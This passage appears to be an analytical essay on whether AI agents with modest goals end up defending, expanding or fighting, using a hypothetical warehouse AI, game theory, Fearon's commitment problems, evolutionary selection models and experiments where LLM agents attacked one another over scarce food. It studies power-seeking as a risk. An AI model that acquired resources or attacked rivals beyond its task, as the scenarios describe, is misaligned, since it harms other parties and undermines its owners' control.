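One more unit of defence adds about Vy/(x + y)² to the expected value of the holdings. The agent should keep adding units until this falls to 1, the cost of a unit. Solving for x gives its best reply:

x = √(Vy) − y.

If the rival spends V or more, the best reply is to spend nothing. The table shows some other cases for holdings worth 100.

| Rival spends | Agent's best reply | Chance of keeping the holdings | Agent's expected payoff |
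|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 81 |
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The best reply never exceeds 25, a quarter of V. If the rival also values the holdings at 100 and calculates the same way, each side spends 25, the only level at which both are giving their best reply. Without a rival, the agent would keep the full 100 and have no reason to spend anything.

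Rivalry therefore makes a contented agent spend, but the size of its stake limits how much. The agent should spend less against a much stronger rival, and should give up the warehouse if the rival is stronger still. An arms race that grows without end must come from something this model leaves out.

V measures how much the agent would sacrifice to keep its holdings, which may have little to do with their size. An AI that wants only one small warehouse may be willing to use up almost anything to keep it. As with the spare units in the previous section, the limit depends on how much the agent gives up for each unit. If it gives up c instead of 1 for each unit of defence, the most it should ever use is V/(4c) units. When c is one-thousandth, that is 250 units for every unit of V.

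### Offence and defence

Jervis separates two questions about whether attack or defence has the advantage. One is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The other is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or wait.

The contest model can represent the first question. Suppose each unit of defence is as effective as four units of attack. If both sides value the holdings at 100, each spends 16, and the agent keeps its holdings 80% of the time. If attack is instead four times as effective as defence, each side still spends 16, but the agent keeps its holdings only 20% of the time, and its expected payoff falls from 64 to 4. Defence is then a poor way to stay safe, so the agent has a strong reason to look for another.

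Rivals may give an agent with limited aims a reason to expand. Jervis considers the security dilemma at its worst when a state can be secure only by expanding, because states that would gladly give up expansion in return for security guarantees must then act like aggressors. In 1799, France's leaders wanted to keep the territory and satellite regimes gained in the Revolution and sought no new conquests. But they believed they could protect these gains only by going on the offensive and breaking up the coalition against them. France's neighbours had little reason to care that its motive was defensive.

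At the start of the First World War, European governments had the same aims on land and at sea but behaved differently, because they expected attack to work on land and defence to work at sea. Their leaders thought that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilization and gain a decisive advantage, which put them under pressure to attack. At sea, they knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications favoured the defender, so each navy prepared to defend itself, as Jervis notes. The belief about land warfare that pushed them to attack was false, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage.

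When defence is clearly stronger than attack, or when rivals can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, an agent can make itself safer without posing much of a threat to others.

### Deals that nobody can enforce

Two rivals who both foresee the losses from fighting should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) offered two main explanations for why they fail to find one. Rivals may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would prefer some deal to fighting, but at least one would have an incentive to break it and nobody can enforce it. Fearon argued that the security dilemma doesn't by itself explain the failure, though it may well encourage arms races and competition for territory.

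An advantage in striking first can create a commitment problem. Suppose two agents are dividing something worth 1, and each would lose 0.15 by fighting. If whoever attacks first wins 60% of the time, each agent can expect 0.45 from a surprise attack, so any split that gives both more than 0.45 will keep the peace. If the attacker wins 70% of the time, each can expect 0.55, and no split gives both more than that. Both would still prefer an equal split to a fight in which neither had surprise, but neither could trust the other to stick to it. Repeated interaction, which supports cooperation in many games, doesn't help here because an agent that trusts wrongly may not survive to the next round.

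Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. Even in July 1914, leaders did not think that every possible settlement would leave someone wanting to attack. They had already been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of workable settlements and so make other problems more dangerous. He also warns that "offensive advantage" can also mean that total victory and total defeat both become more likely, in which case states that care mostly about survival may become more reluctant to fight.

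### Gains that accumulate and rivals that grow

The contest model covers only one prize, and its limit of V/4 rises if losing that prize would make other losses more likely. Suppose a depot is worth 10 to the warehouse AI and its warehouse is worth 100. If a rival holding the depot could block deliveries, losing it might raise the chance of losing the warehouse from 10% to 60%. The depot is then worth 10 in itself and another 50 for protecting the warehouse, so the most the AI should spend on defending it rises from 2.5 to 15.

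How far into the future the agent cares also matters. Suppose the warehouse produces benefits worth 1 each year, and losing it would be permanent. If the AI values each year at 99% of the year before, the warehouse is worth 100 today, and it may be reasonable to give up as much as 25 years' worth of benefits to defend it. At 99.9%, that rises to 250 years' worth. An AI that cares only about deliveries before Friday therefore has little at stake, while a patient agent can have reason to make very large efforts even if its needs are modest.

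Fearon describes a similar problem with territory. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the result was a damaging war that both sides clearly wished to avoid. But Fearon argues that two sides can avoid this particular reason for war if they can divide the territory into pieces small enough that no single transfer causes a jump in military strength, because they can then adjust the balance gradually.

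An agent has a reason to act early if it expects a rival to grow stronger. Suppose two operators depend on the same fleet of trucks. The whole fleet is worth 1 a year to either of them, and each values next year at 0.9 of this year, so having the fleet permanently is worth 10. The older operator has a 70% chance of winning a fight this year, but only a 30% chance from next year, when the newcomer will be stronger. A fight costs the older operator 1, and the winner keeps the fleet permanently.

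If the older operator fights now, it can expect 7 − 1 = 6. If it waits, the most the newcomer can offer is every truck this year. From next year, the newcomer will demand 80% of the fleet, since the older operator would rather accept the remaining 20% than fight with poor odds. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, so the older operator fights. It loses a full year's use of the fleet by fighting, which is four times the most it should give up in a contest over this year's trucks alone.

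A permanent contract that gave the older operator 65% of the trucks would be worth 6.5 to it and 3.5 to the newcomer. The newcomer can expect no more than 3 from a fight this year, so both would be better off with the contract. But once the newcomer is stronger, it will have no reason to honour those terms. The long-term trucking contract that seemed to solve the AI's problem at the start works only if a court will enforce it.

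Fearon derives the general condition for an attack. If the rising rival's chance of winning a fight goes from p₁ to p₂, the future is discounted at a rate δ, and a fight costs the declining side c, then the declining side attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

In the trucking example, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.01. If the newcomer's chance rose only from 50% to 55%, the left side would be slightly negative and the older operator would wait. The condition requires a large shift that the declining side sees coming, but it doesn't require the declining side to expect an attack. The older operator fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later.

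The rising side may also be able to prevent the fight by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon suggests this is one way to understand the European custom of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Powell (2006) later showed that the commitment problems Fearon treated separately share one basic mechanism.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to a race between countries to develop artificial superintelligence. It concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one country succeeds. This is plausible if leaders expect the winner to suddenly become much stronger. If they expect a series of small advances, or don't know who is ahead, the condition for a preventive attack is much harder to meet.

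### The dispute over states

Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether states with limited aims end up expanding anyway. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Kenneth Waltz traced war to anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. He wrote, in a line that Fearon quotes, that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Waltz later argued that states mainly try to keep their positions, so he did not think anarchy makes every state try to grow. John Mearsheimer went further with offensive realism, which holds that states can almost never be confident about each other's intentions. In Yoder and Haynes's account of the theory (*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, 2020), each state must therefore assume the worst, so even states that want only safety compete for power.

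Randall Schweller had already objected to this kind of argument in 1996. He argued that anarchy makes satisfied states compete only if they are unsure of each other's aims. If every state wanted only security and knew that the others did too, none would have anything to fear. States would have plenty to fear if they were known to be greedy, but the cause would then be greed rather than a security dilemma.

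Andrew Kydd argued in 1997, and later with formal models, that satisfied states can remove much of this uncertainty by taking risks that a greedy state would not. Yoder and Haynes set out a version with simple payoffs. Each state gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if it cooperates alone. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner, while a hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. If the states play only once, a benign state should cooperate only if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate.

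Now suppose a benign state thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other is benign, but they play twice, and the first round is for half the stakes. If it cooperates in the first round, it can expect to lose 0.2 in that round, but the chance of finding a benign partner and cooperating again in the second round is worth 0.4. Its expected total is 0.2, compared with 0.1 if it defects at once. A hostile state does better by defecting at once, because it can expect 0.2 from that and only 0.1 from pretending to be benign. Each state's first move therefore reveals whether it is benign or hostile.

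The first-round stakes must be high enough that a hostile state won't find it worthwhile to pretend to be benign, but low enough that a benign state will take the risk. With these payoffs, the method works at 20% trust when the first-round stakes are between 40% and 67% of the later ones, and at 10% trust when they are between 20% and 25%. Kydd's result that a suitable level always exists is correct for this game, but the range of suitable levels is narrow when states distrust each other.

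Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. Intermediate stakes helped benign players identify each other and cooperate, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much smaller than in the model. Benign pairs often still competed, and low initial trust made cooperation substantially harder. The experiment is good evidence that reassurance can work, and that people use it less well than a perfectly rational player would. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have more time and information, or about AI systems, which may not share human biases.

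Fearon's commitment problem arises even when rivals understand each other perfectly, so better information about motives would not solve it. But it does require something that both rivals want more of. If two AIs are each satisfied with their own warehouse and both know it, neither has a reason to demand anything when it becomes stronger, and Schweller's argument holds. Modest goals are not enough to prevent the problem if the AIs need the same trucks, or if an owner might retrain the neighbouring AI next year, just as a new government might change a state's aims.

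Whether a state should assume the worst about its rivals also depends on how often states that are off their guard disappear. Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that roughly a third of the states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2000 ceased to exist, most of them through force. Buffer states between two rivals were especially vulnerable. Violent state deaths became rare after 1945, even though there was still no world government. Offensive realists are right that states have had reason to fear for their survival, but the constant lack of a world government can't explain why the danger fell so much. Assuming the worst made more sense for a nineteenth-century buffer state than it does for most states today.

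### Experiments with artificial agents

In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo ran an early experiment on how two learning agents affect each other's prospects. One agent, representing a human, first learned to move around a small maze alone. The researchers then froze its behaviour and trained a second agent, representing a powerful AI, to do as well as possible in its presence. They drew each agent's rewards at random, so that the two had unrelated goals, and kept the rewards fixed during training. After repeating this with many pairs of goals, they calculated each agent's average power in every possible arrangement of the two, using a version of Turner and colleagues' definition.

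Arrangements that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less. The correlation between their power was −0.54 for short-sighted agents and −0.32 for far-sighted ones, where −1 means perfectly opposed and 1 means perfectly matched. When Harris and Suo barred the agents from occupying the same square, the correlation became about −0.45 for both, so the rule reduced conflict between short-sighted agents and increased it between far-sighted ones. The short-sighted agents both lost options when they were next to each other, so both did better apart. The far-sighted AI had the most power where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor.

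An agent can therefore benefit from blocking a neighbour even if its goals have nothing to do with harming that neighbour. But the experiment is only partial evidence about agents with limited aims. The random rewards depended on both agents' positions, so each agent could care directly about where the other was. This helps explain why they were in conflict even when they could pass through each other. An agent that cared only about its own square would have had no reason to mind the other until the no-sharing rule applied. The human also never adjusted to the AI, and the maze contained nothing to accumulate.

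Language models allow a different kind of test, because researchers can put the same model under different pressures. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) placed 16 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a grid with a limited supply of food. The title refers to a psychological law that performance is best under moderate stress. On each turn an agent could gather, move, rest, train, trade or attack. Each turn also used up a fixed amount of the agent's food, and an agent that ran out died. The prompt described the agent's condition, its neighbours, its recent actions and what it could do next, but gave no advice about strategy, cooperation or survival.

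Attacks made up 9–14% of actions even at moderate pressure. The number of attacks fell as food costs rose, so desperate agents might seem more peaceful.

| Food cost per turn | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

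Pasichnyk attributes the fall in attacks to agents dying before they could fight. The share of actions that were attacks supports this, since it fell only from about 12% or 13% of 648 actions at the lowest cost to 9% of 201 at the highest. Trade was highest at a cost of 5, but that peak comes from a single run.

In another run, where survival was easy and the agents competed for chances to reproduce, all attacks stopped. Easy access to food alone doesn't explain the change, because attacks were common in the survival runs even when food was just as easy to get. The reproduction run also used a smaller grid, had fewer turns and gave the agents new actions, so it's unclear which difference stopped the attacks.

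The model's weights stayed the same throughout, but its goals may have changed. Nobody gave the agents a goal, and a model that reads about food, health and attacks may conclude that it is supposed to win a survival game. A different description could lead it to a different conclusion. The choice of model may matter too. Pasichnyk cites experiments by Xie and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4o and Gemini attacked at rates above 80% when resources were scarce.

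The simulations also varied how much food the agents needed, which is different from varying what they expected their neighbours to do. An agent might attack because it expects to be attacked, or because a dead neighbour leaves more food on the grid. To separate these motives, an experimenter could give every agent a secure food supply and tell only some of them that their neighbours can attack.

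## How selection changes a population without changing any agent's goals

When owners keep transferring buildings from slow-growing warehouse AIs to fast-growing ones, the average AI becomes more expansionist, even though each one behaves as it did when its owner installed it.

### Variation, heredity and differential propagation

The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, and a population will change while all three hold. Its members must differ (variation), different types must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and offspring must resemble their parents in whatever affects those rates (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

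The warehouse AIs vary in their reinvestment share, the fraction of output they put into further growth. If the heavy investors win more buildings, the AIs propagate at different rates. Heredity holds if each newly won building gets a copy of the winning AI with the same setting. If owners instead filled new buildings with systems picked at random from a catalogue, the heavy investors would still win more buildings every year, but the population's mix of reinvestment shares would stay the same.

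Lewontin's conditions do not require genes, because any process that makes offspring resemble their parents will do, including culture. Nor do they require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, selection is taking place even though neither strain deprives the other of anything.

On a broad view, selection does not even require copying. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) recounts the theorist George Price's view that selection is distinct from reproduction and can apply to collections of inanimate objects. A single AI that grows from one building to forty raises the average in the same way as forty copies would, provided we count by building and the AI stays the same as it grows.

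Training a single model is a different process. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as development and uses "selection" only for what happens when people copy, modify or abandon whole trained models. Researchers disagree about whether commercial AI systems will evolve in this sense, though AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* argues that they will probably meet all three conditions.

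### A fixed number of places

The usual way to calculate the effect of selection is the replicator equation, which Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, describe as still the most widely used equation in its field:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that is type i, and fᵢ is that type's fitness, the rate at which it grows or is copied. The population's average fitness, weighted by each type's share, is f̄. A type gains share only if its fitness is above this average, so a type that grows by 5% a year loses share in a population that grows by 8%. The agents' goals affect these shares only through their effect on fitness.

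If the population changes in separate generations, a type's new share is xᵢwᵢ/w̄, where xᵢ is its current share, wᵢ is the number of successors each member leaves, and w̄ is the average number across the population. Each generation multiplies the ratio of type 1's share to type 2's share by w₁/w₂.

Suppose a region has 10,000 warehouses and no room for more. Every lease lasts one year, and landlords then divide the new leases among the types of AI in proportion to what each type spent on bids. Each warehouse produces the same output. Type A spends all of its output on bids, while type B spends half and pays the rest to its owner. Each warehouse run by A therefore wins twice as many new leases as one run by B, so the ratio of A's warehouses to B's doubles every year.

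| Year | Odds of A to B | A's share | Buildings run by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 9,900 |
| 1 | 2 to 99 | 2% | 9,802 |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% | 9,252 |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% | 7,557 |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% | 4,361 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% | 882 |

Over the first seven years, the average reinvestment share rises from 50.5% to about 78%, though every A still reinvests everything and every B still reinvests half.

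Lewontin gives a biological example that is even faster than a doubling. Evening primrose pollen carrying one version of a gene succeeds 2.7 times as often as pollen carrying the other. If nothing opposed this advantage, the less successful version would become ten times rarer in 2.3 generations.

Selection also takes longer when the favoured type is rarer at the start. If only one building in a million belonged to A, A would take 20 years to become the majority instead of seven. If no building belonged to A, it would never become the majority. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves a similar result for a population whose environment suddenly changes. When each lineage's behaviour is fixed, the expected time to adapt grows with the logarithm of how rare the best-adapted lineage is, and it has no upper limit. When lineages can also learn and pass on what they have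 learned, the population adapts even if no member had the right behaviour at first. So if no warehouse AI reinvested everything at first but nearly all of them come to do so, the sorting of existing types cannot be the whole explanation, and something must have changed the AIs or their copies.

### How a designer can cancel selection

The Price equation separates these two sources of change. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives its common form:

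w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here the trait z is the reinvestment share. Its population average is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. As before, w is the fitness of each type and w̄ is the average fitness. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between an agent and its successors, and E means the average over the original population. Multiplying by w gives more weight to agents with many successors. People often call the last term the transmission term, but Frank stresses that it covers every change other than selection.

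In the first year of the leasing example, w is 1 for type A and 0.5 for type B, so w̄ is 0.505. The covariance is 0.002475, and the transmission term is zero because copies are perfect. Dividing the covariance by w̄ gives a rise of about 0.0049, so the average reinvestment share goes from 50.5% to 51.0%.

Now suppose the designer resets every new copy to a reinvestment share of one half. Each A still wins twice as many leases as each B, but its successors' reinvestment share is 0.5 lower than its own. The transmission term becomes 0.01 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.005, which is about twice the size of the selection term and has the opposite sign. The average falls back to 50% because the AIs that go into the buildings A wins don't inherit its high reinvestment share.

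A designer who catches only some of A's copies can still have a large effect. If she resets a fraction r of them each year, A's share of the buildings eventually settles at 1 − 2r. That share is 80% if she resets one copy in ten and 40% if she resets three in ten. If she resets half or more, A disappears. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes many biological problems as a similar balance, in which selection can shape a trait only to the extent that imperfect copying doesn't erase the gain.

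Resetting cancels selection among copies of one designer's system, but the practice of resetting must also survive selection among designers. Suppose one designer resets her copies, a second does not, and owners buy from whichever designer's systems hold more buildings. The first designer's customers will then drift to the second, and resetting will become rarer for the same reason that type B did.

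The Price equation also helps distinguish selection from a strategic response. If each AI had raised its own reinvestment share because of the threat from a new rival, the average could still have risen from 50.5% to 78%, but the whole change would be in the second term. To tell the difference, an observer needs to know which later AIs descend from which earlier ones, not just the yearly averages.

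Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, whom Frank quotes, complain that this equation is the equivalent of a tautology and that people who use it can wrongly think they have built a model. Frank agrees that it is an identity and doesn't by itself contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds, but he defends it as a way of separating selection from everything else. In the warehouse example, the equation can divide up a change already measured, but predicting the change requires knowing who will win the leases. A positive covariance also doesn't prove that the trait caused the wins, since heavy investors might happen to have better software.

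### Losing share and being displaced

Suppose space is open, so anyone can build a new warehouse without taking an old one. One type of AI holds 99 units and never adds to them. Another starts with 1 unit and grows by 10% each period. The second type overtakes the first in the 49th period. After 100 periods it has about 13,781 units, and the constant type still has its 99 units, but its share of the total has fallen from 99% to 0.7%.

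The replicator equation describes both growth into open space and the contest over leases. *Towards a replicator dynamics model of age structured populations* derives it from types that each grow exponentially at their own rate, with no limit on the total. *Density games* (Novak, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2013) presents the same equation for a population whose size stays constant because the death rate adjusts. In the open-space example, if the growing type doubled each period, it would reach 128 units after seven periods, against 99 for the constant type. Its share would be 56%, the same as in the leasing example. The constant type would have lost nothing, though, while type B lost more than half its buildings in the leasing example.

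An agent loses share when its fraction of the total falls, and it is displaced when others end up with what it used to hold. An agent with a bounded goal need only care about displacement. If 99 units were enough to run its warehouses well, they are still enough when another agent has 13,781. In the same situation, an agent that wants to be the most influential operator in the region has lost nearly everything it cared about, even though it still has its warehouses.

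Losing share can also lead to displacement later. In the contest model from the previous section, if both types put the same fraction of their units into a fight, the constant type's chance of winning equals its share, which is 0.7% after 100 periods. The constant type is safe only while the larger type can't attack or has no reason to.

The space may also run out. If the region had room for 10,000 units, the growing type would fill the free space during the 97th period. After that, it could grow only by taking the other 99 units.

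Shares become a worse guide when space is limited and types would grow at different rates even on their own. Tarnita and Traulsen show that calculating the shares then requires tracking total numbers too. In one of their examples, the replicator equation predicts that one type will drive another to extinction, but the two coexist if the type predicted to lose has its own growth rate 50% higher than its rival's.

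### Selection among language-model agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up a population of AI agents in which selection could operate but the agents could not strategize. Twenty agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. A typical problem was (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. Nobody told them how the market paid, that they could go bankrupt or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

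Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it produced. To break even, an agent therefore had to be right at least 80% of the time in the accuracy market and average no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market.

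When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The rewriting instruction did not mention the market either.

The researchers also ran a neutral condition with no payments or bankruptcies. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each of the three conditions ten times.

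| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Replacements per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.74 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.99 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2 |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. This rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it suggests that Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, and that longer working leads to better answers. Such a bias belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. The accuracy market finished 27 points above the neutral condition, a significant difference, so selection probably caused some but not all of its 57-point rise. The neutral runs may exaggerate the bias, because they had nearly three times as many replacements in which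 it could build up.

The token market is better evidence, because selection there had to work against any copying bias. Its final accuracy was 57 points below that of the neutral condition, and it used less than half as many tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception is the rise in token use in the accuracy market, which did not differ significantly from the neutral runs. A control that banned replacement and copying could not have revealed a copying bias.

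Accuracy fell in the token market, although nobody rewarded wrong answers, because accuracy is correlated with token use (0.82 across the 1,751 agents in the experiment). Charging for tokens favoured prompts with phrases like "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", and an agent that doesn't write out its working usually gets five-digit multiplication wrong. An owner could get expansion in a similar way. If systems with more sites happen to deliver faster, an owner who keeps the fastest systems will end up with systems that acquire sites, even though the owner never rewarded acquisition.

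The ancestry of the final agents also shows how strong selection was in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from just one of the original twenty agents. This never happened in the neutral runs, where the final agents descended from an average of 6.7 founders. In the accuracy market, the average was 5.1.

Each agent kept the same prompt from the round it entered until it went bankrupt or the run ended, and the underlying model stayed the same throughout. The population changed because some prompts disappeared and rewritten versions of others replaced them, not because any agent learned anything.

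Selection favoured accuracy in one market and brevity in the other, rather than expansion. The agents had no territory to acquire, and they could neither see their balances nor spend them on copying themselves. Successful prompts multiplied because the researchers copied them, and the researchers would also have copied a prompt that told its agent to stay small if the market had paid for that. The experiment is good evidence that selection can transform a population of AI agents that know nothing about it, but it gives no reason to think that selection will usually produce agents that want to grow.

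The researchers also supplied all three of Lewontin's conditions themselves, much as *Economy of Minds* (2026) deletes bankrupt agents and mutates wealthy ones to improve a system. The researchers' own agents never traded or communicated, and all ran on one model.

### What poor copying prevents

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argued that competition for limited resources is not enough to produce much evolution. He was answering a claim that selection pressure exists wherever competing actors can pass on their characteristics, and he wanted to know how much selection pressure there is.

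Yudkowsky's main example is the corporation. Corporations compete, occasionally spin off new companies and sometimes die. But much of a corporation's character comes from its senior officers, who can't be copied into a new company. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can accumulate for no more than about four generations. DNA is copied much more accurately, with roughly one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A gene with a 3% advantage therefore lasts long enough to spread through a population, which takes 768 generations by Yudkowsky's estimate, and a second gene that depends on the first can then arise.

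How far selection can raise the average reinvestment share depends on how accurately agents are copied. Suppose selection adds one percentage point to the average in every generation before copying, but each copy keeps only half of its parent's advantage over the original setting. The total gain after copying is half a point in the first generation and three-quarters of a point in the second, and it never exceeds one point. If copies keep 90% of the advantage, the limit is nine points. With perfect copying, the gains continue until something else stops them.

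Yudkowsky accepts that incompetent corporations go bankrupt, so the ones we see are more competent than average. He compares this to stars. A star that burns for longer is more likely to be visible tonight, but new stars don't inherit its longevity, and nobody expects stars to develop complex machinery for staying lit. In his view, the complex features of corporations come mainly from human intelligence, and bankruptcy adds only a little further sorting.

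The market experiment at first seems to contradict him, because behaviour changed enormously in both markets even though the prompts were copied loosely and gains had little time to accumulate. Claude could add or remove sentences and change the framing when it copied a prompt. The accuracy market replaced about 19 agents per run, less than one full turnover of the population, and the token market replaced about 49.

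But Claude could already do long multiplication by writing out the steps, so a prompt only had to encourage or forbid this. Yudkowsky's argument concerns complex adaptations, which need many improvements in sequence, and the experiment doesn't test whether prompts could evolve those. It does show that selection can produce a simple change with large effects even when copying is fairly poor.

A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay made this point with tiny self-replicating machines that each have a circuit to stop them multiplying. If an error gives one machine offspring without a working circuit, those offspring could multiply exponentially after a single step of selection. The change that makes an AI expand may be just as simple. In the leasing example, type A differs from type B by one number. Weak heredity is therefore a good reason to doubt that selection alone will produce an elaborate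 strategy for growth, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will spread a simple one that already exists by design or accident.

Yudkowsky also describes a way for designers to prevent selection, which he takes from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. They could encrypt a machine's copying instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles the whole message. A miscopied machine would then fail instead of passing on a slightly different design. Encryption works on the selection term of the Price equation, because fitness can't covary with a trait that hardly varies, whereas a reset works through the transmission term. For the warehouse AIs, the equivalent would be to give every building an identical copy whose reinvestment share nobody can edit, so that none could gain an advantage by reinvesting a larger share than the others. This protection would end as soon as one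 owner installed a different system.

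## When selection rewards expansion and when it rewards restraint

In the leasing example, type A won because its extra bids brought in more buildings and did it no harm. If the heavy bidders had also ruined one another, a milder type might have won. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), John Maynard Smith and George Price offered a way to work out which type wins. They wanted to know why animals with dangerous weapons so often settle disputes by display, without serious injury.

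### Hawks and doves

In the Hawk–Dove game, which grew out of their article, two agents compete for a prize that adds V to the winner's fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its fitness by C. A dove displays strength but retreats if the other attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect (V − C)/2. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. Two doves can expect V/2 each.

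A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade a population that plays it. Let E(S, T) be the payoff to an agent that plays S against one that plays T. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy T,

E(S, S) > E(T, S), or E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

The part after "or" covers ties. If newcomers and the established type do equally well against the established type, the established type must do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.

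A population of doves is never stable, because a hawk among doves gets V where a dove gets V/2. A population of hawks is stable if the prize is worth more than an injury costs. If C is greater than V, hawks lose on average when they meet each other, and a dove that always retreats does better. Suppose a share p of the population are hawks. A hawk's average payoff is then p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, and a dove's is (1 − p)V/2. The difference between them is

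(V − pC)/2,

which is zero when p = V/C. Below that share hawks do better and become more common, and above it they do worse and become rarer. With a prize of 40 and an injury cost of 100, the population settles at 40% hawks.

| Share of hawks | Hawk's average payoff | Dove's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 | 18 |
| 40% | 12 | 12 |
| 70% | −9 | 6 |

The same balance can arise if every agent plays hawk in 40% of its disputes, and that mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable.

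Everyone averages 12 at this balance, although a population of only doves would average 20. If injuries became less severe, so that C fell to 30, hawks would displace every dove and average only 5. Selection therefore doesn't maximize the population's payoff, and whether it spreads aggression depends on how much harm the loser of a fight suffers. Warehouse AIs that fight over every depot should become more common where a lost fight means a small fine, and rarer where it means bankruptcy.

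Maynard Smith later added a strategy called bourgeois, which plays hawk when it already holds the prize and dove when the other agent does. If each agent is the holder in half of its disputes, two bourgeois agents never fight, so with V at 40 and C at 100 they average 20. A hawk among them averages 5 and a dove averages 10, so neither strategy can spread. A warehouse AI of this type would fight to defend its own building and leave its neighbour's alone. It would need to know who was there first, but it wouldn't need goodwill. The rule wouldn't restrain it from taking land that nobody holds yet.

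### Open frontiers

Cane toads have had plenty of unclaimed land to move into since Australians released them in north-eastern Queensland in 1935 to eat insect pests. According to *Constructing an Invasion Machine*, the toads spread 1–15 km a year in the first decades and 55–60 km a year later.

In 2006, Benjamin Phillips and colleagues reported that the first toads to reach new areas had longer legs than later arrivals, and that longer-legged toads travelled faster. Hudson, Brown and Shine (2016), in *It is lonely at the front*, found a more complicated pattern when they measured more than 3,000 wild toads from Hawai'i and Australia. Relative to body size, legs were shortest in places that toads had colonised 11–20 years earlier, and longer both at the front and in the oldest populations. Females had the longest legs at the front, while males had the longest legs in long-established populations.

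*Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads. As the invasion crossed tropical Australia, the distance toads moved rose from about 20 to 200 metres a day. Toads moved relatively little in French Guiana, where the species is native, and in Hawai'i and eastern Australia. Hawai'i had little vacant habitat, and cold nights slowed the spread down Australia's east coast. These places differ in many ways besides the amount of vacant habitat, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. But offspring raised in captivity inherit much of the difference in movement, so local conditions can't explain all of it.

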